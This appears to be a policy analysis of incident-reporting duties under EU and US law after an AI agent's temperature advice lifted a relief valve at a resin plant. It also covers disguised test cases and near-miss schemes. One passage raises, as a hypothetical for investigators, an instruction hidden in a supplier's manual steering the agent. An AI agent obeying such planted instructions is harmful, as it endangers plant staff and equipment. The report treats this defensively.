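Suppose first that the resin plant is in the EU, has 60 employees and keeps enough flammable liquid on site for Seveso III to apply.

Seveso III defines a major accident as an event, such as a large emission or fire, that leads to serious danger to people or the environment. The valve sent 30 kg of vapour where the designers intended, so the plant owner probably has nothing to report. Governments must notify the Commission of larger accidents, including any that release at least 5% of the quantity that puts a site in the directive's upper tier. For the most dangerous class of flammable liquid, that is 2.5 tonnes, more than 80 times what the valve released. Governments should also report near misses of particular technical interest, but they can report only those they hear about.

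The directive requires the plant to have its own procedure for recording and investigating near misses. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites at least every year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, and can ask to see these records.

NIS2 covers chemical manufacturers of this size, but it doesn't require a report of this incident. The agent's command was authorised and the controller stored it correctly, so nothing compromised the data, and losing one batch is not a severe disruption. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require a report either, because nobody exploited a vulnerability. Both conclusions could change if the agent chose 78 °C because of an instruction hidden in a supplier's manual. The event would then be an attack, and the 24-hour deadlines might apply. On the first day, investigators should therefore read the documents the agent retrieved, before they examine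 anything else about its reasoning.

The agent isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so Articles 26 and 73 would not apply even after 2027. If they did, the scrapped batch probably wouldn't count as serious damage to property. The Commission's draft guidance treats such damage as serious when the property can no longer serve its purpose and the loss exceeds 5% of the purchase price. Any ruined batch literally meets that test, but the guidance also takes scale and monetary value into account, and this batch was a single vessel of resin.

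For a waterworks, by contrast, the threshold can look too high. If a similar mistake stopped the pumps for six hours, the disruption might be serious, but it would not be irreversible. The draft guidance's examples of irreversible disruption include contaminated water and destroyed equipment that can't readily be replaced. If the waterworks can't tell within two days whether the damage is permanent, the guidance still calls for an initial report.

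If the plant were in the US and held at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid, OSHA's process safety rule would apply. A runaway reaction that lifts the relief valve could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, so the plant owner would have to begin an investigation within 48 hours. The report would have to describe the event, the contributing factors and the recommendations. It would stay at the plant, where OSHA could ask for it.

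This is the only rule in the table that clearly produces a document about this incident, and that document might not mention the agent. The plant's data historian shows that the operator approved 78 °C. The rule requires the team to include somebody who knows the process, but not somebody who can read an agent's log. CISA and its partner agencies advise plants to include AI in their incident response plans, and a plant's plan should name somebody who can read the log.

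The Chemical Safety Board requires no report because there was no death, serious injury or substantial property damage. A separate pollution law requires immediate reports of certain releases, but the threshold for formaldehyde, an ingredient of many resins, is 100 pounds, and 30 kg is only about 66 pounds. CIRCIA would not apply even if it were in force, because the agent acted with authority. The plant could still report voluntarily. According to Mascellino, users of CISA's new form are asked whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat, but bad advice from an authorised agent is none of these.

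| Time after the valve lifts | Who learns what |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The control-room operator and shift supervisor know that it lifted |
| The next morning | The process engineer and plant manager see an approved setpoint change in the historian |
| 48 hours | In the US, the investigation must have begun |
| Perhaps a week | The investigators read the agent's log and discover its part |
| Up to three years | In the EU, an inspector may find the event in the near-miss file |
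| No deadline | The integrator and the provider learn of it if somebody at the plant writes to them |

In this case, no law in the table ensures that the provider finds out. Using a sealed Gemini model would not change this, because nobody was seriously harmed and Google would not know of the event. The plant owner and integrator can partly solve this by contract. A clause could require the plant to report any event in which the agent's output contributed to an alarm, a shutdown or a lost batch, and require the integrator to pass the technical part of the report to the provider within five working days.

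### What a useful report contains

The code of practice requires a provider's report to include the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrections and the root cause. The resin plant can share most of this without revealing its recipe.

| Item | What the plant sends | What stays on site |
|---|---|---|
| Event and harm | A relief valve on a stirred reactor lifted; one batch lost, no injuries | Pressures, product name, value of the batch |
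| Dates | When it happened, when staff noticed, when they identified the agent's part | Names of the shift |
| Model | Hash of the model file; version of the harness | The full system prompt |
| Chain of events | The agent proposed a lower temperature without checking for a change of raw material, and a person approved it | The recipe and the supplier's name |
| Correction | The gateway now blocks the agent's temperature changes for the first batch of any new material | The gateway's settings |

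The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a draft form, has entries for the date of the incident, the date of detection and the date when the company realised it had to report. These dates are worth recording separately because long gaps between them would reveal weak monitoring, even if the fault was minor.

A summary like this fits on one sheet of paper. An engineer can carry the sheet out and retype it on an office computer, so no file crosses the air gap. It is enough to warn other plants, but it doesn't let the provider reproduce the fault. For that, the provider needs a test case, which the plant can disguise:

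1. An engineer loads the same model, prompt and tools on the test computer and repeats the original request 100 times. Suppose the agent overlooks the new raw material 40 times.
2. The engineer changes the names and numbers. The supplier's product becomes "material A", 80 °C becomes 110 °C, and the other temperatures move to match.
3. The engineer runs the disguised request 100 times. If the error appears about as often as before, the disguise has preserved whatever causes it. If it appears only three times, the engineer restores the details one by one until it returns.
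4. A chemist from another department tries to work out the recipe from the disguised version. If the chemist succeeds, the engineer changes more.
5. The plant sends the text, the hash of the model file, the settings and the number of errors.

The provider can then run the same test on its own copy of the model, and later on a corrected version. But a test case shows only the model's part in the incident. No test of the model would reveal that the plant also failed to tell the operator that the new material was slower.

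An investigator needs the full records, which can stay at the plant for an inspector to read there. The summary can include a hash of the records so that the inspector can check that nobody has altered them since. Article 26 will require owners of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but a Seveso inspector may not come for three years. Keeping the records for five years, as OSHA requires for investigation reports, would be safer.

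The plant should copy everything before starting repairs. Under Article 73, an integrator must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect the investigation, and the Commission's draft guidance says such alterations include software updates and changes to log files. At the resin plant, no law prevents the process engineer from rewriting the system prompt the next morning, but doing so without first saving a copy would make step 1 of the test impossible.

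The right kind of report depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several purposes, including preventing repeat incidents, finding new risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance. A test case is best for preventing repeats. An insurer would rather have 200 short summaries and the number of commands the agents issued, so that it could calculate an incident rate.

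### What made near-miss schemes work

Aviation has the best-known scheme for learning from events that harmed nobody. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting confidential reports in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over in 1976, and its staff remove identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA also waives penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, as long as there was no crime or accident and the pilot has a clean recent record.

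Denmark provides a clearer test of legal protection. In 2001, it passed a law that made aviation reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Peter Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic control company said in 2003 that the company received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Controllers were surely not making 65 times as many mistakes, so the increase shows that people report more when it is safe to do so. The figures don't measure how many accidents this prevented.

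The vent stack involved in the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, had released flammable vapour in eight earlier serious events over about ten years. The Chemical Safety Board found that the company had not investigated most of them. The European Commission publishes accident reports from Seveso sites in a database called eMARS, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, runs one in which member companies share incident reports anonymously. These databases cover the relevant kinds of reactor incident, but plants would have to add the agent's role and the hash of the model file to their reports.

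Industries also run information-sharing centres, such as WaterISAC for water utilities, which mainly circulate warnings about attacks. Their staff know the plants, and their members already trust them. In the US, a 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that infrastructure associations asked Congress in November to renew it for ten years. But the law covers threats and defences against them, so a plant that shares an ordinary fault, such as advice that ignores a new raw material, may get no protection even if Congress renews it.

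The aviation schemes suggest that reports should go to a body that has no power to punish, and that people should benefit from reporting. A regulator's enforcement office would therefore be a poor choice to receive reports of agents' near misses. The provider alone would also be a poor choice, because it has a commercial reason to keep them quiet. An existing process-safety body could collect the reports, remove the names and send the technical part to the provider.

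Such a scheme would not need many members to be useful. Suppose staff at a plant using a faulty model would notice a particular mistake only about once every 500 days. If 20 of the scheme's 100 member plants use that model and report half of the mistakes they notice, the scheme would receive a report about every 50 days. Within six months it would have three or four reports, probably enough for somebody to recognise a pattern.

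### The plant's reasons for silence

Liability is the first reason a plant's lawyers will give for not reporting. If a worker falls ill next year, a report that admits the agent's part in the release could end up in court. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, a provider's report of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant can still use the facts in it. In the US, companies can ask CISA to protect voluntary reports from disclosure under a programme for critical infrastructure, though it is unclear whether an ordinary model fault would qualify. A factual summary that doesn't speculate about blame reduces the risk. Failing to report is also a legal risk. If the valve lifts again and somebody dies, the agent's log and the investigation file will show that the company knew about the fault.

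In theory, a scheme can protect a plant's reputation by removing its name from the report, but if only four plants in a country make this resin, their customers may guess which one it was. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting AI developers anonymise and combine their reports, and the same method would work here. The scheme could delay publishing until it had several similar events from different plants, or describe the vessel only as "a stirred reactor". The delay would be acceptable as long as the integrator and provider received their versions at once.

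Some plants will not report incidents because reporting is a burden. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one cyber incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. A company that already files several reports will not welcome another that no law requires. A plant can reduce this work by writing one internal record with all the dates and facts and copying from it for each report. For the reactor incident, the investigation has to produce most of that record anyway.

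The staff may have a simpler reason for not reporting: the operator approved the change and expects the blame. If managers discipline the operator, they will hear about the next such event only if the valve lifts. The plant can copy the aviation rule by promising not to punish anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, with exceptions for sabotage and deliberate violations.

Security is the best reason for withholding some details. A public notice that a named plant uses a certain model, and that the model misses changes in raw material, would help an attacker choose a target and plan how to spoil a batch. But the provider can reproduce the fault without knowing the plant's name or location. The plant can send the test case through the integrator, and the public notice can come after other plants using the model have had time to protect themselves.
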